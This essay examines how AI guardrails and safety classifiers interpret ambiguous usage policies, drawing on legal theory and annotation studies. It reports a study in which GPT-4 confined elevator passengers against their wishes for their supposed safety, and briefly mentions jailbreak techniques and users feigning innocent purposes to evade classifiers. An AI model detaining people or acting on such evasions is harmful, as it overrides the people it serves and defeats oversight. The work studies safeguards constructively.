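# How AI guardrails resolve ambiguity in the written policies they enforce

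## How a written policy becomes a decision to block or allow

An AI guardrail is an automated system, separate from the main model, that checks users' requests, the model's responses or people's posts against a policy and can block, reroute or flag them. Providers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use guardrails to enforce their usage policies, the published rules for what users may and may not do. Online platforms use them to enforce their policies on members' posts.

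Usage policies are written in ordinary language, so two careful people can read the same rule and disagree about whether a message breaks it. This is called interpretive ambiguity. A guardrail still has to decide whether to block or allow the message, usually while the user waits, and for far more cases than any staff could read. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025 alone, and a ban is only the most severe of the available sanctions. A person or a piece of software therefore has to settle what the policy means before the user sees a result, and this can happen at several steps.

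### The steps from policy to verdict

Whoever writes the policy first decides what to prohibit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* consists mostly of short prohibitions that apply to everyone, with extra requirements for high-risk uses such as medical advice. For example, users may not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". That is clear enough for most users, but much less helpful to someone labeling ten thousand messages, some of which will be harsh book reviews or quarrels between friends.

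Providers therefore write a second, longer text, the operational rules, and often keep it unpublished. Anthropic calls its version a classifier's "constitution". *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of harm; the one on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Its designers kept a rule only if a borderline case would be undecided without it, so that the document, not the labeller's opinions, would determine the answer. They generate the model's prompts, the labellers' guidelines, the customer documentation and the test cases from the same file, so all of these at least start from one reading. Testing is needed to show whether 300 lines leave less to disagree about than one line, since each added rule also brings new words to interpret.

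*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available guardrail, adds that a policy must specify both the behaviour to block and the contexts to preserve, including journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. A category name such as "cyber abuse" can sort data by topic, but it covers both harmful and legitimate requests and doesn't show how to separate them. HaloGuard's developers settle the policy text before they generate any training data. Much of the interpretation happens at this stage, when a staff member turns "bully" into a list of what does and doesn't count, which the user normally never sees.

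Developers then give the guardrail the operational rules, either as labelled examples or as a prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first method. A model without the usual training to refuse writes queries across all the categories of the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers create variants of the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), while trying to preserve the meaning. Because the annotator is a model, its interpretation of the constitution, right or wrong, shapes every example it writes.

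At runtime, the guardrail gives each case a score that estimates the probability that the case violates the rules. It acts if the score is above a threshold that the provider's staff chose in advance. Some guardrails return only a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". In those, the threshold is inside the model, where staff can't adjust it directly.

Staff also choose what happens to a flagged request, such as blocking the response or handing the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged queries instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Separately, Anthropic's Safeguards Team may act against an account on suspicion of a violation by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access. Anthropic says a block "does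 not by itself indicate a violation". The guardrail has flagged one exchange under the operational rules, and nobody has yet found that the user broke the published policy.

If the provider offers an appeal, a reviewer looks at the case again and may overturn the decision for that user. When wrong decisions accumulate, staff can also revise the operational rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. A revision applies to all later users, and staff can make one without changing the usage policy.

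### Where each design keeps the meaning

The same policy can end up in quite different places, depending on how the guardrail works.

A trained classifier learns the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a model that judges content under any policy a developer supplies, describes this older design. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a written policy and train the classifier on them. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the boundary from what distinguishes the unsafe examples from the safe ones. That boundary is stored in the classifier's numerical weights, so rewriting a rule changes nothing until someone produces new examples and retrains the classifier. In the meantime, enforcement can differ from the written policy without anyone having chosen that.

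A policy model receives the policy along with each case. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) defines the task formally. The input is the content x and a policy document of K clauses, P = {p1, …, pK}. The output is a verdict of safe or unsafe and, for unsafe content, the set of violated clauses, P*. Because the model takes the policy's meaning from the text, the policy's author can change that meaning by editing the text, and the new wording applies from the next request. P* also shows a reviewer which clauses supposedly applied.

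The verdict does not depend only on the policy's text, though. Li and colleagues took cases that violated a policy, deleted only the clause or clauses that each case violated, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it then should. It changed in 82% of cases with Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, when the model reasoned step by step, but in only 36% with DynaGuard-8B, a model built specially for reading policies. Reordering the clauses was enough to lower DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. When a model still answers "unsafe" after the violated rule is removed, it is presumably relying on what it learned in training. Both models are small, and larger ones may well follow the text more closely. But anyone who edits a policy still needs to test whether the guardrail enforces the edit.

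The remaining design looks up similar past cases. Its policy is a store of cases with settled labels, plus some measure of similarity, and staff change it by adding, removing or relabelling cases. Deployed examples are hard to find. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes one, in which the company computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This narrowest form of lookup recognises only images that somebody has already classified and leaves new ones undecided. A research method called CaseLaw also uses past cases to decide new ones that merely resemble them, which requires interpretation because someone has to define what counts as a resemblance.

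Providers mix the designs. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some working from a prompt and others fine-tuned. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to flag any content in the sensitive area, then has a slower reasoning model judge the flagged content against a detailed set of categories. Content that the fast classifiers miss never reaches the model that works from the written rules, so even a well-written rule has no effect on it.

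Providers mix classifiers with models that reason directly from the policy largely because the reasoning takes so much computing power. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy. A provider with a stable rule and plenty of data therefore has a reason to use a classifier, even though it is slower to revise.

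### Four sources of doubt

Doubt about a case can arise in four ways. They are worth keeping apart because each calls for a different remedy.

Vague words are the most familiar source of ambiguity in a policy. Anthropic, for example, forbids users to "glamorize" suicide or "trivialize" graphic violence. A leaflet that recommends suicide to teenagers clearly breaks these rules, but readers may well disagree about whether a bleak comic novel does. Definitions and worked examples reduce the doubt but rarely remove it.

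Two rules can also conflict. The Usage Policy prohibits using Claude to identify "specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", but the same section exempts content moderation. If a city council wants Claude to find abusive comments on its own web page, both rules seem to apply. An order of priority between the rules would help, and Anthropic supplies a partial one by allowing the exemption only if the moderation does not serve a prohibited purpose. But applying that condition here still requires deciding whether removing abuse from a council's page is censorship, which is a vague term.

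A policy can also be ambiguous about cases its author did not foresee. The rule against bullying and harassment protects "individuals", and someone who had only that line would have to guess whether it covers a chatbot that a user is tormenting. If the author never considered the question, studying the word more closely will not answer it. Someone has to make a decision, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it added a line about its own models.

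A guardrail may also lack facts about the user's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for software vulnerabilities, which a defender does to repair them and an attacker does to break in. Everyone may agree that the rule forbids looking for vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, and still be unable to tell which case they are looking at. Strictly speaking, this is a lack of facts rather than interpretive ambiguity, so it has to be resolved with evidence about the user instead of a reworded rule. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a Cyber Verification Program that works this way. Security professionals whose work the classifiers interrupt can apply for reduced blocking, and the provider then applies the same rule knowing more about them.

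### One clause, four cases

Anthropic added a rule that users may not engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Behaviour violates this rule only if it is sustained, needless, either abusive or cruel, and directed at the model.

Anthropic published some guidance along with the rule. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that the company means extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* quotes the exclusions: common forms of frustration and pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. These exclusions appear in the announcement but not in the abuse clause, so any person or machine applying the clause from the policy text alone has to work without them. Anthropic did write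 the exemption for security research into the policy itself.

Enforcement does not require a classifier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the main response on Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code remains Claude's ability to end the conversation, after which the user can start a new one. The model that receives the abuse is therefore the first to assess it. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the available wording does not explicitly mention bans, but Anthropic's general power to suspend or terminate access covers every prohibition in the policy.

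Four hypothetical cases show where the difficulties lie.

Suppose a programmer whose code has failed for the fifth time sends Claude one furious insult. The message is abusive, unnecessary and aimed at Claude, so the decision depends on whether the abuse is "sustained". A single message is not sustained on any ordinary reading. An evening of insults would be harder to classify, because the clause doesn't specify a number of messages or days, and competent readers will start to disagree somewhere between one outburst and a long campaign.

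A novelist spends three weeks on a role-play in which a jailer taunts a prisoner played by Claude. The cruelty is sustained, and the jailer's lines are as cruel as the novelist can make them. The decision depends on the phrase "toward our models". The cruelty is aimed at a fictional character, which favors allowing the role-play, as does the exclusion for dark creative themes. If the plot thins out until only the taunts remain, a reader may begin to doubt that there is still a story, and the decision then also depends on whether the cruelty is "needless".

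Suppose a researcher sends Claude several thousand hostile prompts to find out whether rudeness affects its answers. EconoTimes describes a similar experiment in which ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% on a set of multiple-choice questions when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. How to classify this case depends on what "needless" means, since the hostility is the thing under study. If the researcher never mentions the study in the prompts, the hostility has a purpose that an observer can't see. It may then fit "no discernible purpose" without being "needless", because only the first phrase depends on what an observer can make out.

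Finally, suppose a user insults and degrades Claude every day for a month, purely for enjoyment. The clause exists for cases like this, but the abuse can go unnoticed if the user opens a new chat each day. A judge that receives one conversation at a time gets thirty short outbursts, none of them "sustained" on its own. However precisely the policy defines that word, recognizing the pattern requires the account's history. Claude's optional memory can carry some context between chats, but the user may have it switched off.

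### How a threshold settles doubt without interpretation

A guardrail can decide cases like these without answering the questions above if it has an estimate of how likely the content is to violate the policy, and of how harmful it would be to wrongly block it or wrongly allow it.

Let p be the probability that a request is a violation. Let C_false be the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a missed violation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the guardrail blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is smaller than p × C_miss, and rearranging gives the rule:

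p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed violation and a wrong block are equally harmful, the guardrail blocks a request when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If a missed violation is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose 10,000 requests each have a 2% chance of being a violation, and count each wrong block as one unit of harm. Blocking them all stops about 200 violations but also blocks about 9,800 harmless requests, for 9,800 units of harm. Allowing them all causes 200 × 99, or 19,800 units. By this arithmetic, the guardrail should block all of them, even though 98% are harmless and nobody has worked out what the policy means.

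The threshold can also be high. If a provider used a guardrail to enforce the abuse clause, and thought that cutting off an innocent user was nine times worse than missing a cruel one, the threshold would be 90%. Rerouting lowers the threshold because a user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets nothing, which reduces C_false. The provider can therefore justify rerouting users more often than blocking them.

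The formula is standard decision theory and does not describe any provider's documented procedure, but Anthropic's practice resembles it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. That question does not violate the Usage Policy under any reading. It triggered the switch because of how much Anthropic feared missing a harmful biology request.

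A single score also doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. A score of 30% might mean that three in ten annotators would call the message abusive. It might also mean that all the annotators agree on the rule, but three in ten people who send such a message intend harm. A clearer rule would help in the first case and more information about the user would help in the second, but applying a threshold to the score gives the same decision in both.

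The rule has another weakness when the policy is unclear. It works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred requests scored at 1% is a violation. To check that, someone must label a sample of requests as violations or not, and the labels for ambiguous requests depend on how that person reads the policy.

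## What legal theory says about unclear rules and who reads them

Judges, like the people who label requests for a guardrail, must decide what a rule means before they can say whether someone broke it. Legal philosophers have long argued about how much of that interpretation comes from the rule's words and how much the judge adds. The best-known version of the argument is about a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

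### Open texture

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people couldn't communicate, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Logic can't settle the debatable cases, because someone must decide whether a toy car is a vehicle before applying the rule to it. Hart wrote that "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him", where the "classifier" is a judge or anyone else who applies the rule. He thought such a decision could still be reasonable, since good arguments can support an answer without proving it.

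Hart later called this feature "open texture". The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had argued that all language is open-textured, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open texture that goes beyond its language. Hart appears to answer yes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace there is worth excluding cars. If they never thought about electric toy cars, they haven't decided whether some of that peace should give way to children's fun. More exact wording wouldn't reveal the answer, because there isn't one yet. Anthropic was in this position when its policy protected only "individuals" from harassment and it had to decide whether to protect its own models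 too.

The chapter also helps to compare trained classifiers with policy models. Hart imagines two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to do the same, so the boy must guess whether it matters which hand he uses or whether the hat has to go under the seat. A classifier that learns from labelled examples has a similar problem, while a policy model gets the rule in words. Hart argued that words and examples differ less than they seem to, because in a doubtful case the words only point to a clear example, and the reader still has to judge whether the new case is similar enough in the respects that matter. Switching to a policy model should therefore remove some guesswork from ordinary cases but leave the doubtful ones open.

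Hart also did not think that rule-makers could avoid the problem by fixing every definition in advance. If the park authority declares that anything with wheels and a motor is a vehicle, it settles the question of the toy car, but it also bans motorised wheelchairs, which it may never have considered. Hart called this settling questions "in the dark". A 300-line set of operational rules runs the same risk, since each line also applies to cases that its author never saw.

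### Purpose in the easy cases

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, published alongside Hart's article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Lon Fuller (1958) objected that readers rely on a rule's purpose even when the case looks easy. He asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would apply if local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal there. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but as a memorial it makes no noise and endangers no one. Fuller thought the ordinary car seems like an easy case only because readers already know roughly what the rule is for. They would exclude a noisy car whether the rule protects quiet or people out walking, so they don't notice that they have relied on its purpose.

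Another of Fuller's examples is closer to what a guardrail does. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. A judge who went only by the word "sleep" would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. Fuller suggested that a judge could do the reverse and still be faithful to the law.

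A guardrail that relies on wording can make both mistakes. It may block someone who pastes in a threatening message from a former partner and asks how to respond, because the message is abusive. If the former partner then asks politely for help finding that person's new address, the guardrail may allow the request because it contains no harsh words. HaloGuard's developers try to prevent the first mistake by listing contexts to preserve, such as victim support, which in effect writes part of the rule's purpose into the rule.

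*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. Fuller's example of a truck used as a memorial shows only that the ordinary meaning of a word sometimes gives a foolish answer, and most trucks that people drive into parks are not memorials. A rule's purpose can be unclear too. A silent electric car would be acceptable if the rule were about noise and unacceptable if it were about safety, and the words "no vehicles" don't settle which. Guardrails face a further difficulty because people who want harmful help can invent an innocent purpose for asking.

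### Precise rules and broad standards

A policy's author can also leave a question open deliberately. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit, its content before people act. They leave a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", for a court to fill in afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be simple or very elaborate.

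Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so the better choice depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose a precise rule takes 1,000 hours to write and a standard takes 10, but a reviewer needs one minute per case under the rule and ten under the standard. The rule takes an extra 990 hours (59,400 minutes) to write and saves nine minutes per case, so it saves time overall after 6,600 cases, which a large provider might well exceed in a day. This helps explain why providers turn a one-line prohibition into hundreds of lines before they train anything. Policy models weaken the argument a little because they can apply a vague standard almost as quickly as a precise rule, though they may not apply the standard well.

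Precise rules also cause errors. Anthropic's clause about its models uses a standard, "sustained" abuse. A provider could replace it with a rule against sending more than twenty abusive messages in a week. Lawyers would call that rule overinclusive if it caught the novelist whose fictional jailer taunts a prisoner for three weeks, and underinclusive because it would miss the user who torments the model for fun but stops at twenty.

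In Kaplow's analysis, one of the main advantages of a precise rule is that people can plan around it, but they can do so only if they can find out what it is. When a provider publishes a broad policy and keeps the operational rules private, the guardrail applies a precise rule but users see only a broad standard. The provider has a reason for secrecy, since publishing a limit of twenty messages would encourage people to send exactly twenty. However, secrecy also hurts honest users, who learn where the limit is only when they reach it.

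### What courts have that training pipelines lack

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI systems. In the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A passenger had told the model about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. After some time, it read "harm" differently under the same laws and let them out, on the grounds that holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

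He et al. argue that ambiguity enters when people write a rule and again when someone applies it. Their main example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model criticises and revises answers under written principles, then judges which of two answers follows a principle better. They compare writing the principles to legislation, judging the answers to a court's work, and training on the results to enforcement. Training therefore builds any odd reading from the judging step into the model. The method picks a principle at random for each judgment without checking whether it is relevant to the conversation. Some principles are also extremely broad, such as one favouring the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

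American law has several ways to limit this sort of discretion. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. Courts can disregard a provision if it leads to a result no reasonable person would endorse, so they would presumably allow Fuller's memorial. They can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement, as happened in 1971 to a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. Precedent binds judges to earlier rulings, a hierarchy of laws settles some conflicts, and higher courts review judges' reasoning. Judges also use canons of interpretation, general guidelines for reading legal texts. He et al. find that AI training offers no comparable protections.

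That description fits Constitutional AI, but it fits guardrails less well. Their operational rules serve some of the same functions as agency regulations, and some providers hear appeals. The larger gap is independence, because the staff who write a guardrail's rules generally work for the company that enforces them, and no outside court can strike out a clause for vagueness. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a survey of ways to use law in AI design, attributes the advantages of legal methods mainly to the public legitimacy of law and its institutions. A company doesn't gain that legitimacy by borrowing a canon of interpretation.

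The canons may still make verdicts more consistent, as they often did in experiments by He and colleagues. But someone has to choose which canons to use. Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method as a design decision, with options including textualism, which follows the words, and purposivism, which follows the aim. A developer thus chooses a side in the dispute between Hart and Fuller for every user at once. Hart also noticed that canons are themselves general rules in ordinary language, so they need interpreting too. A model told to read a rule narrowly still has to decide how narrowly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) applies Hart's point to Constitutional AI, and quotes the method's researchers as conceding that a principle as general as "good for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the AI system.

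### Putting the policy in the prompt

Policy models change who does this interpreting inside a company. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at the music service Spotify (2025), describes the older arrangement, in which policy specialists wrote guidelines, annotators tried them on hypothetical cases and reported problems, and engineers trained a classifier on the resulting labels. Using a policy model, which the paper calls policy-as-prompt, removes much of that sequence. The policy specialist now has to know how the model reacts to different wording, and an engineer who rewrites a sentence to improve accuracy may be changing the policy, possibly without any training in policy work. Even layout can matter, since the paper reports that two versions of a prompt with almost the same average accuracy gave different verdicts on some requests.

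This makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a policy model removes a harmless post, the fault may lie in the policy's wording, in the model's reading of it, or in an interaction between the two. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it, like the ones programmers keep for software. They admit that it is hard to know what to log, because recording every comma is tedious but even a comma may change what the guardrail enforces. They also worry that policy writers will come to prefer rules that models handle easily over rules that fit their communities.

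Merging the jobs has benefits too, since a policy author can test a new sentence within minutes instead of waiting for engineers to retrain a classifier. Palla and colleagues mostly predict how teams will change and don't measure whether merged teams make better or worse decisions, so it remains uncertain whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Editing a policy's text also does not guarantee control over the result. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on the standing instructions that developers give language models and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. They warn regulators, who have begun to treat these instructions as something to govern, about a "false sense of control". The reviewed papers date from 2022 to 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well the newest models follow instructions. Still, the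 warning is consistent with the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that some policy models kept returning "unsafe" after the violated clause was removed.

A separate objection applies even if a model follows its prompt perfectly. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that communities govern themselves through moderation, and that written rules are only one part of it. Volunteer moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as local norms change. If a model takes over enforcement, the volunteers get less experience applying the rules and lose some of the knowledge they need to improve them. *Metis AI* (2026) gives a philosophical reason to expect this. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, it holds that a community's continuing practice, more than the text, determines what a rule means in a new case. A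 prompt that contains only the text of the rules omits that practice.

The objection is persuasive for a forum that runs itself, but weaker against a provider like Anthropic, whose users never had that kind of control over the rules. It also does not show that communities must lose their practices. Volunteers could decide the hard cases themselves and let a guardrail remove obvious spam, and Neumann, Turk and colleagues accept models as assistants to human decisions. The guardrail would then have to recognise which cases are hard, and it could fail at that too.

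### How far a guardrail resembles a judge

A judge hears arguments from both sides, so Fuller's sleeping passenger could have told the court that his train was delayed. The judge may take months to decide and often gives written reasons. A guardrail usually returns a score in moments, without reasons, and the user gets no chance to argue first.

Some policy models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, explain their verdicts, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. Hart considered a similar suspicion, that judges decide by hunch and then pick a rule to justify the decision. He thought most judges were sincere, and that their sincerity could be assessed from how they behaved before and after a decision, including whether they criticised their own departures from the rule. Policy models can be tested more directly by deleting a rule and running the same case again, as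 Li and colleagues did.

A judge cannot forget a case and decide it again with one word changed. One group of researchers notes that theorists had built formal models of how institutions shape the reading of statutes, but could hardly vary the conditions across many cases. With language models, researchers can run thousands of scenarios under different instructions and count the disagreements. A provider can do the same before release to find out where its guardrail is inconsistent.

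Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. He et al. acknowledge that rewriting a rule until interpreters agree doesn't guarantee that their reading matches what the rule's author meant. A shared guardrail also repeats a misreading for every user, whereas separate judges sometimes disagree, which shows that the rule is unclear.

A guardrail's verdict can be wrong only if the policy has a meaning that doesn't depend on the guardrail. Hart explains this with a game that has an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but they can be mistaken because the scoring rule exists apart from them. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Blocking the question "What is protein?" would be a mistake because the Usage Policy clearly allows it. But for a borderline insult that no author,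 annotator or reviewer has considered, there may be no correct verdict. The guardrail's verdict then determines what the policy means for that user, and the provider may never learn that the policy left the case open.

Hart believed that settled rules guide most conduct, and he complained that legal theorists tend to either ignore or exaggerate the uncertainty in rules. But we can't learn from legal theory what share of messages about harassment or self-harm are truly doubtful. On a service with a million messages a day, a share of 1% would mean 10,000 doubtful decisions daily, and a share of 20% would mean 200,000. To estimate the share, someone has to give several readers the same messages and policy and count how often they disagree.

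## Annotation studies: why labellers disagree under the same policy

Unclear wording causes only some of the disagreements between annotators, who may be people or models. Others arise because annotators misread their instructions, or because they understand the question but disagree about what is harmful.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label AI responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. The responses came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset that has no detailed labelling guidelines. Each pair of models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both came from the same developer. Earlier research found that people disagree more than models do on such tasks, so the researchers estimate that a new group of human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 of the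 dataset's labels.

### Three reasons for a split vote

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish mistakes in doing the task, unclear policy wording and real differences of values.

Annotators can easily make mistakes when a dataset pairs a user's request with a model's answer but allows only one label. An annotator who is supposed to judge the answer may mark it unsafe because the request was vile, even though the model refused. Better instructions, training and spot checks can fix this without changing the policy.

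A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. The policy's author can clarify the wording by adding a sentence about quotation. He et al. used a panel of model judges to test how much this kind of rewriting helps.

Labellers can all understand the question and still disagree because their values differ. People who use a reclaimed slur among themselves may see no harm in a post that an outsider finds abusive. More training would only teach one side to give the expected answer. The provider has to decide whose view the policy should follow, and Oesterling and colleagues recommend open deliberation about how to accommodate the other views.

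Most datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which hides the cause. Suppose ten annotators label a history lesson that quotes a slur, and six vote "safe" and four vote "unsafe". The four may have skimmed the text and missed the quotation marks, thought that "offensive language" includes quotations, or believed that slurs do harm in a classroom no matter who is being quoted. The dataset records "safe" in all three cases, so a classifier trains on the same example as it would after a unanimous vote, and the provider can't tell whether to retrain its annotators, rewrite the rule or reconsider it. If the six had misread the task, the dataset would still record their label as the correct one.

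The causes of disagreement can't always be separated, even in theory. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that a model should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who tries to make it exact has to choose between rival ideas of equality, so clarifying the rule leads to a dispute about values.

### Inferring an annotator's rules from their labels

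Asking annotators to explain their labels takes a lot of extra time, and the answers may be wrong. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and language models' explanations have a similar problem. Oesterling and colleagues therefore tried to find the cause of disagreements by working out each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

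To build a vocabulary, the researchers first had GPT-4o list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that mattered to safety. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining phrases and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts. Software then compared every text with every concept and found about ten per text on average. A concept shows only that a text mentions ammunition, for example, not whether the mention is harmful. The annotator makes that judgement, and the researchers wanted to isolate it.

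Next, they fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight of zero or more, adds up the weights of the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other learns a short list of rules, each naming one or more concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if a text contains all the concepts in any one rule. A rule might require both a weapon and an offer to sell it. Both versions treat a text as safe by default, because it is easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that makes it safe. Because every annotator's model uses the same set of concepts, researchers can compare two people's rules and look for the ones that only one of them follows.

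The paper's summary gives over 80% accuracy at predicting language models' labels, but the detailed results are more mixed. On BeaverTails, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across the five models, and on a second dataset it ranged from 74% to 80%. Accuracy was higher on BeaverTails' original human labels, at about 90%. Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a method works if it labels responses safe by default. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the learned rules predicted 73% of labels correctly but caught only 47% of the responses the model had marked unsafe.

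Two other tests checked whether the learned rules reflect how annotators decide. In one, the researchers had GPT-4o label responses under an instruction to treat weapons as safe, and separately under an instruction to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the rules learned from its labels relied on drugs when weapons were treated as safe, and on weapons when drugs were. In the other test, GPT-4o edited unsafe responses to remove the concepts that had supposedly made them unsafe, and the original annotator labelled them again. The new label matched the prediction in a majority of cases, although some of the edits only added a disclaimer. The method can therefore suggest where two annotators differ, but someone still has to read the cases to confirm it.

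### What people disagreed about in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues then used DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. The users in these conversations try to provoke the model, and the annotators judge whether the model's response is safe. Safety experts also gave each conversation a "gold-standard" label. The researchers learned a list of rules for each annotator and compared it with a list learned from the experts' labels.

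Some annotators marked safe responses unsafe because the user was offensive. They had mistakenly judged the whole conversation rather than the model's response. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and a third group objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which might encourage the user to continue. The experts labelled both kinds of response safe. The researchers attribute these two objections to ambiguity in the instructions, which don't make clear whether changing the subject is enough, and they concede that the annotators had a point.

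The researchers also compared demographic groups by learning rules from each group's majority label. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the model suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education marked this unsafe as possible medical advice, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe. Most groups had some such rules that a majority vote of all the annotators would have erased. The researchers stress that they have not shown that age or education causes these judgements, and that nobody should use the results to predict an individual's views.

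It is harder to say which of these disagreements are about values. Oesterling and colleagues cited unclear instructions when annotators objected to a model that changed the subject, but cited values when millennials in particular objected. Both explanations may be right, but the labels can't be used to distinguish between them, and the researchers acknowledge that their method shows who disagrees about what, not why. A more direct test would be to add a sentence saying whether changing the subject is acceptable and ask the same people to label the conversations again. If their labels converged, the old wording was probably part of the problem. However, annotators can follow a rule they think is wrong, so the researchers would also have to ask them whether they agree with it.

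### How much the annotator decides

Many training datasets leave annotators even more freedom than DICES does. Annotators see two responses and choose the better or safer one, often with few instructions, and developers then train models on these choices. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) draw on Hart, among others, to compare these annotators to a judge whose legal principles conflict or don't cover the case. They measured this discretion in two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

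They started from a list of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful". For every pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o which response followed each principle better, and allowed it to answer "neither". If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and the annotator has nothing to decide. If two principles favour different responses, they conflict. For example, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer to a medical question, but "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring users to experts. If no principle favours either response, the annotator can choose freely.

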